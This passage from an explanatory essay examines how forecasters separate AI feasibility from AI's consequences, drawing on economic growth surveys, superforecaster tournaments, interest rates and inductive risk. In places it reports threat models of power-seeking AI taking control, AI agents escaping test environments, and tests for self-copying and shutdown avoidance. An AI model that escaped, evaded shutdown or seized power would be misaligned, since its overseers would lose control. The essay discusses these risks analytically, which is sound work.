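The calculation also treats slow and moderate progress as one scenario. If one economist expects slow progress and another moderate progress, some of their disagreement about AI progress will count as disagreement about AI's effects. This probably doesn't change the result much. Moving 30 percentage points of probability from slow to moderate progress would raise a growth forecast by about 0.2 points (0.3 × 0.6), compared with a typical spread of about 0.6 points in the economists' forecasts from disagreement about effects.

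Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that respondents may have imagined different machines while reading the same description. Each scenario combined mental work with robotics, and a respondent might expect rapid progress in one and slow progress in the other. Respondents' written explanations suggest that those who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by expecting faster progress in software than in robots. The researchers therefore think the problem had a limited effect.

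In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group it surveys regularly, a shorter version of the questions. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a probability of 20 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in the main survey, and the median superforecaster gave it 15 per cent, compared with 10. Yet Karger and colleagues found little difference between the two surveys' economic forecasts. The panel was made up of different people, and many answered later, so the comparison can't show that anybody changed their mind. But it is what one would expect if people can become much more confident about AI's progress without expecting a very different economy.

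### "About the AI, not about the economics"

Karger and colleagues present their result as an answer to Tom Cunningham, an economist who reached the opposite conclusion in 2025. "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics," he wrote. He thought the disagreement among forecasters came mainly from their views on how quickly AI's abilities would improve, and less from their views on its present economic impact, the speed of adoption, and how easily its work could replace human work.

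*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists fourteen published estimates of how much AI will add to growth, with the assumptions behind them. Twelve are below three percentage points a year, and the lowest is 0.07 points, from the economist Daron Acemoglu. The other two are 18 points, from Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and 30 points, from a model built by the research group Epoch AI.

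Much of this range comes from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. Acemoglu assumes that AI could affect 20 per cent of the tasks in the American economy and that firms could profitably automate 23 per cent of those within ten years, which is 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Korinek and Suh's 18 per cent comes from a scenario in which machines can do every task within twenty years. The same economic theory would predict a larger effect from 100 per cent of tasks than from 4.6 per cent.

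The Epoch model fits Cunningham's explanation less well. Its creators say growth could exceed 20 per cent a year when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks. That share of tasks is between six and seven times Acemoglu's, but the growth rate is nearly 300 times his estimate of extra growth. The comparison is crude, because Acemoglu's share is a total for ten years and the Epoch figure describes one moment. Still, a large part of the gap comes from an economic assumption in the Epoch model, that people would spend the extra output on more computers, which would do more work and produce more output to invest.

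AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), by Anton Shenk, traces the range of forecasts to three questions: which tasks AI can do, how far institutions will slow its use, and whether AI can automate innovation. The first concerns feasibility, the second concerns consequences, and the third involves both, since AI would have to be able to make discoveries and those discoveries would have to raise growth. Shenk describes the gap between Acemoglu's and Korinek's forecasts as 25-fold, but this compares Acemoglu's ten-year total with Korinek's figure for one year. On a yearly basis the gap is about 250-fold.

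Shenk also suggests evidence that could settle each question. On the question about tasks, he would count it in Acemoglu's favour if copywriters' pay fell while nurses' and teachers' pay held up. Acemoglu thinks AI will struggle with work that depends on context and has no clear measure of success. The test is weaker than it looks, because nurses' pay might also hold up if AI could do their work but the law did not allow it to.

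Cunningham and Karger's group measured different things. Cunningham compared published estimates, many of them produced by models, and a model's creators may not believe its output. Erdil, who led the work on the Epoch model, said he did not personally expect US growth to average 30 per cent over the next ten years. Karger and colleagues asked people for their own beliefs, but few of those people held the extreme views that make Cunningham's range so wide. Karger's group also capped growth at 10 per cent when combining forecasts, to stop outliers from dominating the variance.

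One respondent who did hold such a view, the blogger and superforecaster Bayesian Investor, described the experience in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026). On the February panel, he gave rapid progress a probability of 49 per cent and predicted average growth of 32 per cent a year between 2030 and 2050. He doubts that the AI experts in the main survey were typical. The researchers listed 2,209 people in the AI industry, before removing duplicates, and only 30 completed the survey. He suspects that those who expected the least from AI were the most willing to take time away from their work.

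Bayesian Investor also points out that the scenarios stop in 2030. He expected AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s whether progress up to 2030 was moderate or rapid. Somebody else could choose the same scenario and expect AI to improve little after 2030. Their forecasts for 2050 would then differ because they expected different technology, but the survey would record a disagreement about the technology's effects. He thinks this matters less for the 2030 forecasts, and finds it plausible that most of his disagreement with the typical respondent about that year is about how fast AI will be adopted.

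Both conclusions can therefore be right about the forecasts they describe. Expectations about AI's abilities explain much of the gap between an estimate of 0.07 points and one of 18. Among economists who nearly all expect growth of a few per cent, beliefs about the effects of those abilities explain most of the disagreement. Neither conclusion explains why people at AI companies who predict an economic upheaval disagree with economists who don't. Researchers could investigate that disagreement better by recruiting many more people with extreme forecasts, describing AI's abilities in 2040 as well as in 2030, and asking everyone what would follow.

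### Superforecasters and the risk of extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute had already looked for the source of a disagreement about whether AI will cause human extinction. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts spent months estimating the chances of disaster and trying to persuade one another. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3 per cent. The discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

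The superforecasters, too, were closer to Ben than to Ana, because they gave a low figure even though they thought advanced AI was possible. The tournament also asked whether Bostrom, who had written a well-known book on superintelligence, would say by 2100 that AGI existed, and they put the chance at about 75 per cent. If they thought extinction by AI required AGI, their two answers imply an extinction risk of about 0.5 per cent once AGI exists.

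For its report *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute then recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, most of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks in 2023 reading, debating and looking for the causes of their disagreement. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that AI able to surpass human performance in more than 95 per cent of economically important areas would exist by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88 per cent.

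The two sides agreed on this question, but that made almost no difference to their dispute. By the end, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, down from 25 per cent at the start. The median sceptic put it at 0.12 per cent. Dividing these figures by the chance that the AI exists gives the risk if it is built, which is about 23 per cent for the worried group and 0.13 per cent for the sceptics. The two sides therefore differed mostly about what would follow if the AI were built, though the size of the gap is weak evidence about people in general because the institute chose participants with strong opposing views.

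Part of the remaining dispute was about timing. When the institute asked about the risk of either extinction or a severe and lasting decline in human wellbeing over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median estimate rose to 30 per cent, and the worried group's was 40 per cent. So many sceptics thought AI might well end badly, but expected this to take much longer than a few decades. Neither side expected events before 2030 to resolve much of the disagreement. The most informative question they found was whether testers would discover that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down, and they expected the answer to close only a small part of the gap.

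### Carlsmith's six premises

Twenty-two people who agree that powerful AI is coming but disagree about the risk of catastrophe still have a lot to resolve. The question of what the AI would do can be divided into smaller ones, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith did in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy. He estimated the chance that AI would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. To do this, he gave a probability to each premise in a series, assuming the earlier premises were true.

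| Premise | Probability | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that is highly capable, makes and carries out plans, and understands the world well enough to see how power would help it | 65% | Can anyone build it? |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | Will anyone build it? |
| It is much harder to build such AI without unintended power-seeking than to build a dangerous version that people still want to use | 40% | Can anyone build a safe version? |
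| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | What follows? |
| This grows until humans have permanently lost nearly all power | 40% | What follows? |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Is that good? |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5 per cent. If people had already built such AI and had strong reasons to use it, the first two probabilities would become 100 per cent and the risk would rise to about 10 per cent. Carlsmith's estimate is therefore low mainly because of the later premises. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

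The premise about safe versions is the most useful part of the table for locating a disagreement. It compares how hard it is to build two kinds of machine, so it is another feasibility question, even though it looks like part of the question of what AI would do. One person may expect little harm because they think engineers can easily build AI that doesn't seek power. Another may also expect little harm, but because they think people will be able to stop the AI after engineers fail to make it safe. Research on controlling AI should interest both of them, but a demonstration of a safe design would matter much more to the first person.

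Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, had criticized arguments of this form in 2016. He called them examples of the "multiple-stage fallacy", because dividing an outcome into many steps and giving each a moderate probability can make almost anything look unlikely. He cited a 2015 article by the election forecaster Nate Silver about Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump won the following year. Silver described six stages that Trump would have to survive and suggested a 50 per cent chance at each, which gives 0.5^6, or about 2 per cent.

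Silver's mistake was in the probabilities he chose, not in multiplying them. If Trump had survived the first four stages, that would have shown he was a stronger candidate than Silver thought, so his chance at the fifth should have been well above 50 per cent. People find it hard to imagine that all the earlier steps have come true and to adjust the next probability enough. They are also reluctant to give any step 98 or 99 per cent, even when that figure is justified. A list of steps can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. For example, Carlsmith's total excludes a catastrophe in which a dictator uses obedient AI to seize power, because that AI would be doing what its user intended.

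Small errors in the same direction can change the total a great deal. If each of Carlsmith's probabilities is 10 percentage points too low, the total should be nearly 13 per cent instead of 5 (with corrected probabilities capped at 100 per cent). If each is 10 points too high, it should be under 2 per cent. Nate Soares, who then directed the institute that Yudkowsky had co-founded, raised this objection in his review of Carlsmith's report. His own estimate was above 77 per cent. Another reviewer, the philosopher David Thorstad, put the risk at less than one in a million.

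The bias can also run upwards. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts, although it can't be. In one of their studies, professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in diplomatic relations than other forecasters gave to a break in relations for any reason. A vivid account of AI taking over might mislead people in the same way, and splitting it into steps would help to correct that. Estimating the final outcome directly before multiplying the probabilities of the steps is one safeguard. If someone's direct estimate is 30 per cent and the product is 5 per cent, they can check the premises for the one they don't really believe.

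## Objections to keeping the two apart

All the methods for locating a disagreement require people to judge whether a machine can be built without also judging what it would do. Some critics say people shouldn't separate the two questions, because arguing about feasibility has political effects of its own. Others say people can't separate them properly, because a technology's expected effects influence whether anyone builds it, its effects can be evidence that it is possible, and nobody can decide that a claim has enough support without considering how harmful a mistake would be.

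### Carrico's "So what?"

In 2007 Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric at Berkeley, argued on his blog with people who expected molecular manufacturing and superintelligent AI. He expected large changes too, but he called their way of talking "superlative", by which he meant that they treated technology as a force that acts by itself and looked to it for the kind of meaning that other people find in religion.

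Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist (someone who wants to use technology to overcome human biological limits), told Carrico that a person either accepts the possibility of molecular manufacturing or doesn't. In *More on Superlativity (The Exchange Continues)* (Amor Mundi, 2007), Carrico agreed that molecular manufacturing was logically possible but asked, "So what?" He thought countless other outcomes were at least as likely. He also argued that people already had the technology to end poverty, and that greed, laziness and short-sightedness kept them from using it. A sympathetic commenter described a plan to cover deserts with solar panels made by nanotechnology and use the power to turn seawater into drinking water. The commenter wrote that the plan would fail its first environmental review, and that access to water is a political and economic problem.

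Another reader, Nick Tarleton, thought Carrico was underrating what a small group could do. In Amor Mundi's *Still More on Superlativity* (2007), Tarleton agreed that motives matter as well as physics, but argued that how much they matter depends on how hard the technology is to build. Politics will shape it at every stage if only a state or a huge company can build it, but what the rest of society wants may hardly matter if a few skilled people can build it with modest resources. How many people it would take and how soon they could do it are largely technical questions, so the urgency of the problem is largely technical too.

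Carrico replied that demands for "technical" debate always kept attention on an imagined far future, while talk about that future had its real effects in the present. He thought this talk encouraged hype, frightened people into accepting authority, and supported the view that ordinary people should have little say over technology. In *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (2013), he later distinguished particular technologies, which affect different people in different ways, from "technology" in general, which he considered a myth that hides the politics.

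Like Smalley's complaint about frightened schoolchildren, these claims are about the effects of belief in the machine, and they are the best part of Carrico's case. Whichever side wins, a debate about feasibility takes up time, makes engineers the relevant experts, and can spread the belief it examines.

But Carrico also relied on a claim about feasibility. He denied that small groups of enthusiasts could bring about such outcomes on their own, because technological change is too complex and unpredictable. If he was wrong about that, Tarleton's worry was justified. So far Carrico has been closer to the truth about AI, since the companies with the most capable systems spend tens of billions of dollars on computers. Tarleton also warned, though, that small groups might take over a technology after someone else had paid to develop it, and a finished AI model is cheap to copy.

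In the comments on Amor Mundi's *The Superlative Summary* (2007), a commenter who signed as "Utilitarian" tried to separate disagreements about technology from disagreements about values. He listed ten of Carrico's views and said which he shared. When another commenter, jimf, called the transhumanists' projections "extremely, extremely dubious", Utilitarian asked what probability that meant. Jimf said a number would only give a false sense of precision, but he then gave one for a specific claim. A member of a transhumanist mailing list had apparently written, in earnest, that he had almost destroyed the world the previous Christmas by trying to program an AI. Jimf put the chance of an amateur doing that by accident at "a fat zero", and Utilitarian agreed at once.

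They had seemed to disagree sharply about whether AI was feasible, but they didn't disagree about this claim. They still disagreed about whether a large, well-funded project might succeed within a few decades, and whether a small chance of success justified funding one. This is good evidence that separating the two questions is useful even in a hostile argument, provided someone states a claim precise enough to assess.

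People can also use technical questions to decide when to change their minds. An anonymous graduate student asked Carrico's side which developments in AI would justify serious work on its dangers, and suggested several, such as software that recognised objects better than humans and software that proved major open theorems. Jimf agreed that some of these would be "pretty interesting". In 2015, software beat a human's score on a standard test of object recognition. Anybody who had taken the list seriously in 2007 would then have had a reason to reconsider the question, which a critique of the believers' psychology could not have given them.

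The physicist Richard Jones mostly sided with Carrico. In *The uses and abuses of speculative futurism* (Soft Machines), he wrote that futurism is really about people's present hopes and fears, and that the transhumanists lacked imagination because they were attached to one ageing vision of the future. A reader replied that Jones might be just as attached to his own preferred kind of nanotechnology. Either side can easily use arguments from motive against the other, and neither learns more about the technology from them.

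Carrico had grown less patient by 2009, when he told an opponent on Amor Mundi that longing to escape weakness and death was not like debating how to land a rocket on the Moon. He was right that the two differ, but someone with that longing can also make a claim about chemistry.

### Cegłowski and the people in robes

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, made a similar case in a talk in Zagreb, published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016). He described people in funny robes coming to your door to announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. If you take what he called the inside view, you examine their arguments and might not be able to answer them. If you take the outside view, you notice that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and you conclude that they belong to a cult.

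Cegłowski argued against superintelligence from both the inside and the outside view. Some of his inside arguments were about feasibility. For example, he suggested that an AI might need a long childhood among humans before it became intelligent, and that it might have no single part that it could repeatedly improve. Others were about consequences. He said a superior mind might not be able to control an inferior one, just as the physicist Stephen Hawking could not have talked an unwilling cat into a carrier.

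His outside arguments were about how believing in superintelligence affects people. If trillions of future lives are at stake, no other problem seems worth working on. If data makes AI better, believers will want to collect as much as they can. If a machine might take over the world, clever people may decide to take it over first. He thought the urgent questions were about how people use existing AI to exploit or watch one another. He quoted the saying that if everybody contemplates the infinite "instead of fixing the drains", many people will die of cholera.

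The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, answered him point by point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. The response says of the cat example that an AI with an internet connection could hire somebody to put the cat in the carrier. Against the outside view, it argues that a useful argument has to work better against false claims than against true ones. For example, a clown who says that two and two make four is as easy to mock as one who says they make five. It adds that anybody who had bet against the Wright brothers because so many earlier people had wrongly believed they could fly would have lost.

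This is a good answer to the question of whether anyone can build superintelligence, but it doesn't address the claim that believing in superintelligence makes people behave badly. MIRI responded to Cegłowski's point about collecting data by saying that it "seems unrelated to AI alignment", the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. It may well be unrelated, but Cegłowski was talking about what believers do, and they might do it whether or not they are right. Newport made a similar complaint about AI companies ten years later.

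The two sides disagreed directly about distraction. MIRI expected attention to one danger of AI to draw attention to the others. It also argued for starting early, since little would be lost if the problem turned out to be easy, and a great deal would be lost by waiting if it turned out to be hard. This argument leaves out the other work the same researchers could have done, which was the point of Nordmann's complaint that ethical attention is scarce.

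People still recommend Cegłowski's talk. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) quotes his remark that AI risk is like string theory, "completely inaccessible to experiment", but leaves out the words that followed, "given our current technology". The technology has since changed. Researchers can now watch AI agents try to escape from a test, and in July 2026 some of them succeeded. His remark was a claim about feasibility, and without that condition it is false.

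### Taking a claim out of its context

Since 2018 people on LessWrong and similar forums have used the word "decoupling" for what Carrico objected to, which is considering an idea apart from its context and from what people might do with it. Drossbucket's *Cognitive decoupling and banana phones* (2019) traces the term to the psychologist Keith Stanovich. The blogger John Nerst used it to explain why some public arguments go nowhere, and noted that science depends on decoupling because scientists have to isolate one variable at a time.

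*Decoupling vs Contextualizing Norms*, by Chris Leong, contrasts two sets of expectations about how to discuss a claim. Suppose that people born in even-numbered years committed murder at twice the usual rate. A decoupler thinks that anyone should be able to state this fact without adding a disclaimer. A contextualizer thinks that a responsible speaker considers the stigma it could create and how malicious people might use it. Contextualizers tend to suspect decouplers of not caring who gets hurt, while decouplers tend to suspect contextualizers of bias. Leong thought that neither set of expectations is right everywhere, but that it is important to keep some places where people can discuss a claim on its merits.

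A critic replied that almost everybody accepts some context as relevant, and that the dispute is over which. This seems right, and it suggests an answer to Carrico. Some context affects how far anyone should trust a feasibility claim, such as whether the company selling a machine paid for the only test of it. If publishing the result would start an arms race, that affects whether to publish it, but it doesn't make the test any less accurate.

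But speakers can't control how listeners will take a claim. *a high decoupling failure*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes people who assess a change in the law, such as legalising a drug, as though it would leave the culture unchanged. Most voters don't separate "this should be legal" from "this is fine", so a campaign for one also promotes the other. An engineer who says only that a machine is technically possible may likewise convince the public that it will be built.

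The political objection therefore limits the separation but doesn't defeat it, because the two questions still need different evidence. However, choosing to debate publicly whether a machine can be built has effects, and people who do so are still responsible for considering them, even if they discuss only whether the machine is possible.

### Predictions that help to come true

The formula multiplies the chance that somebody builds a technology by the chance of an outcome if they do. The causal objection is that the first chance depends partly on what people believe about the second. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Fear of what Hitler would do with one helped to start the American project, although the German project never came close to building a bomb. The graduate student in Carrico's comments concluded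 from this history that people shouldn't discuss a dangerous technology if public discussion would speed it up more than it would encourage precautions.

Claims about feasibility can also be self-fulfilling. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the doubling period to two years. The prediction became known as Moore's law. From the early 1990s until 2016 the chip industry published roadmaps showing how small each part of a chip would have to be each year to keep up the pace. Makers of lenses, chemicals and test equipment could invest years ahead because they expected everyone else to be ready at the same time. A manufacturer that doubted Moore's law still had to plan for it, because its rivals were doing so.

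Someone who asked in 1995 whether engineers could make chips a hundred times denser was asking partly about physics and partly about whether the industry would go on believing that they could. Belief was not enough by itself, as Intel found with its Pentium 4 design. Around 2000 the company expected the design to reach 10 gigahertz eventually, but it never reached 4 because the chips got too hot. The industry's roadmaps coloured a target red if nobody knew how to manufacture it, and engineers called a run of such targets the "red brick wall".

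Expected effects can also distort the second number in the formula. Suppose a new kind of AI is equally likely to be harmless or to have a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If companies would build it in either case, the chance of disaster if they build it is 20 per cent. Now suppose that in half of the dangerous cases they would notice the danger and not build it. They would then build the AI 75 per cent of the time, and the chance of disaster if they build it would be 0.25 × 0.4 / 0.75, or about 13 per cent. The figure is lower because companies have refused to build some of the dangerous versions, not because the AI is any safer, and it would go back up if competition led them to build those versions too.

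### AI that speeds up AI research

The two questions are harder to separate when there is a feedback loop. If an AI system speeds up AI research, one of its effects is to make the next system feasible sooner, and that system does the same for its successor. This is the loop behind Good's intelligence explosion. Google DeepMind reported a small example in May 2025. AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to improve programs, had sped up a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models, which cut their training time by 1 per cent.

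Whether such a loop speeds up or slows down depends on whether research gets harder faster than the researchers get better. Suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling the software's quality doubles the speed of research. Suppose too that each doubling of cumulative research doubles the software's quality *r* times. Each doubling in quality then needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last, but the research goes twice as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long.

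If *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes six months, the second takes a little over four months and the third takes three. If this continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 20 months, which is impossible, so a shortage of something else would have to stop them first. If *r* is 0.8, the second doubling takes seven months and the third takes eight and a half, so progress slows down even though machines are doing all the work. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated *r* for several kinds of software, including a chess program, and got some values above 1 and some below.

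Those estimates come from research by humans, and the calculation leaves out the time researchers spend waiting for computers to run their experiments. Nobody has yet shown how strong the loop is in practice. The evidence for a large speed-up was thin when the AI Futures Project graded its scenario in early 2026. MIRI's expectation in 2017 was far bolder. MIRI said that giving up any of five beliefs would change its view, and one of them was that self-improvement could produce doubling times closer to weeks than to years.

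Because of this loop, a forecaster studying AI that improves itself cannot settle the whole question of feasibility before turning to consequences. The forecaster has to ask repeatedly what the current system can do, how much it speeds up research, and what people can build as a result. These are still separate questions, and a forecaster who merged them could not tell whether an intelligence explosion had failed to happen because AI was bad at research or because companies had too few computers.

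### What interest rates say about AI

Effects can also be evidence of what people can build. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed from scientific journals that leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that an effort to build a bomb had made their work secret, and he wrote to Stalin to say so.

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made an inference of this kind about AI in January 2023. Their evidence was the real interest rate, which is the interest rate after subtracting inflation:

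- Premise: If investors expected AI to bring either explosive growth or human extinction within a few decades, long-term real interest rates would be high.
- Premise: Long-term real interest rates are low.
- Premise: Financial markets are good at combining what people know.
- Conclusion: AI with such effects is unlikely to arrive within the next few decades.

The first premise rests on why people save. People have little reason to save today if they expect to be far richer, or dead, in ten years. If fewer people save and more borrow, interest rates rise. A standard formula for the real rate is *r* = *ρ* + *σg* + *δ*, where *r* now stands for the interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth rate of their spending, *σ* measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as they get richer, and *δ* is the yearly chance that everyone dies. If *ρ* is 1 per cent, *σ* is 1, growth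 is 2 per cent and *δ* is zero, the rate is 3 per cent. Growth of 10 per cent would raise it to 11, and a 5 per cent yearly risk of extinction would raise it from 3 to 8. The argument therefore works whether the AI turns out well or badly.

In January 2023, thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds were paying about 1.5 per cent. Chow and his colleagues concluded from this that either transformative AI was unlikely soon or the market was badly wrong, in which case anyone who knew better could profit by betting that rates would rise.

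Critics have attacked the first and third premises. A worker who expects AI to take their job may save more, which would push interest rates down. A trader who expects extinction has no use for winnings that arrive afterwards. Chow and his colleagues answered that such a trader would still want to borrow and spend now, and could profit earlier if other investors came to share the fear. Profiting early requires other investors to change their minds before the trader runs out of money, and few traders can hold a losing bet for ten years.

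Interest rates are also an imprecise guide to what investors expect. If investors saw a 20 per cent chance that growth would jump from 2 to 10 per cent in ten years, the thirty-year rate would rise only from 3 to about 3.6 per cent, using the same values as before. The rise is small because a bond is worth most to people in the futures where they stay relatively poor, so those futures affect its price most. Many other things could move interest rates by 0.6 points. By the middle of 2025 the thirty-year rate had risen to about 2.6 per cent, but governments had also been borrowing heavily.

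In 2025 Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested the link more directly by looking at American bonds around the dates of major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term rates typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple version of the theory, that would mean the releases made investors expect slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome. It might instead mean that the first premise leaves out something important about how investors respond to AI.

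Even if every premise of the argument from interest rates is true, its conclusion applies only to AI with enormous effects. Narayanan and Kapoor could expect very capable AI within ten years and still predict ordinary interest rates, because they expect slow adoption. Suppose somebody gives a 50 per cent chance to no powerful AI soon, 25 per cent to powerful AI soon with slow effects, and 25 per cent to powerful AI soon with explosive effects. Suppose also that low rates are 80 per cent likely in the first two cases and 20 per cent likely in the third. After seeing low rates, this person should lower the chance of powerful AI soon from 50 per cent to about 38, and the chance that it arrives with explosive effects from 25 per cent to about 8, but raise the chance that it arrives with slow effects from 25 per cent to about 31.

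So the evidential objection shows only that facts about effects can sometimes bear on feasibility. Any inference from effects to feasibility needs a premise about what would follow if the technology were built, and anyone who rejects that premise can reject the conclusion. Keeping the claims apart lets the two sides see where they differ.

### How sure is sure enough

The ethical objection comes from the philosophy of science. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to make value judgements as part of their work. They accept or reject hypotheses, and evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when it is strong enough. That decision depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk.

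Rudner's most dramatic example, which Cegłowski later used to open his talk, was the first test of an atomic bomb. Before the test, physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the explosion could make the nitrogen in the air fuse and set the whole atmosphere on fire. They decided the margin of safety was satisfactory. Rudner thought it would be instructive to know how high a probability of safety they had required. They could use nuclear physics to estimate how likely the fire was, but not to decide how small a chance of killing everyone was acceptable.

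Bertrand Russell gave a cruder rule in a 1959 interview that jimf quoted to Utilitarian. He said it is better not to act if a mistake would be utterly disastrous. His example was burning heretics, which would be terrible if there were the slightest chance that the theology behind it was false. The rule works in that case because leaving heretics alone is safe, but it can't guide a decision when doing nothing could also be disastrous.

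The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and let other people decide what to do. He pointed out that no single threshold of certainty could suit every use. People should be more certain that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus before giving it to children than before giving it to animals. Rudner had anticipated part of this reply, and said that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Jeffrey denied this because having a degree of confidence in something is not the same as accepting a second claim about that degree.

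Jeffrey seems to have won that exchange, but Heather Douglas gave Rudner's side a better argument in 2000. She argued that scientists must make choices that could be wrong long before they have a probability to report. One of her examples was a study of whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver on three occasions between 1978 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. Some slides were borderline. Calling one cancerous makes it more likely that regulators will restrict a harmless chemical, while calling it healthy makes it more likely that they will permit a dangerous one. Any probability later calculated from the data depends on these decisions.

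Douglas distinguished two roles that values can play in science. They may help scientists decide how much evidence is enough, but they must not serve as evidence themselves. A pathologist may look twice at a doubtful slide because a missed cancer would be serious. But the pathologist may not report a tumour on the grounds that dioxin manufacturers deserve to lose money, because that would be an appeal to consequences.

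### Declaring a dangerous capability

An AI company faces Rudner's problem when it has to say whether a new model has reached a dangerous level of ability. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework sets a level called "Critical" for hacking. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems without human help. Saying that a model can do this is a feasibility claim. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, August 2026). OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls.

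"Cannot rule out" would be true whether OpenAI thought the chance that Astra had the ability was 2 per cent or 60 per cent. The phrase means that the evidence failed to meet some standard, and that standard depends on how much harm each of the two possible mistakes would do. A company that treats a safe model as dangerous loses sales and delays useful work, but if it treats a dangerous model as safe, other people may lose far more. If a missed danger would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the company should act as though the model is dangerous when the chance that it is exceeds 1 in 10. If the two mistakes would do equal harm, the threshold is 1 in 2.

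Jeffrey would ask the developer to publish the probability and let others choose a threshold. This has much to recommend it, since a hospital, a software company and a government would each want a different threshold, and the developer has money at stake in the choice. But Douglas's point also applies. Suppose a model fails in all 20 attempts to break into a well-defended system. If the attempts are independent, testers still can't rule out a success rate of up to about 14 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. An attacker who could try 20 times with a model that succeeded 14 per cent of the time would probably get in. To lower the limit to 1 per cent, the testers would need about 300 failures in a row.

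Before publishing a probability, a company has to decide how many tests to run, which tools to give the model, and whether to count an attack that nearly succeeded. A company in a hurry could make each decision defensibly and still end up with a reassuring number. Publishing those decisions with the results would let outsiders see which mistakes the company had tried hardest to avoid.

OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the critical level, and two days later began releasing a version that refused advanced hacking requests. Treating Astra cautiously in August didn't require anyone to believe that it was dangerous, and the great harm a hacking model could do was no evidence that Astra was one. Inductive risk limits how far the two questions can be separated when a developer has to declare a result, because the consequences of being wrong should affect how much evidence the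 developer demands, even though they don't affect whether the model can break into the system.
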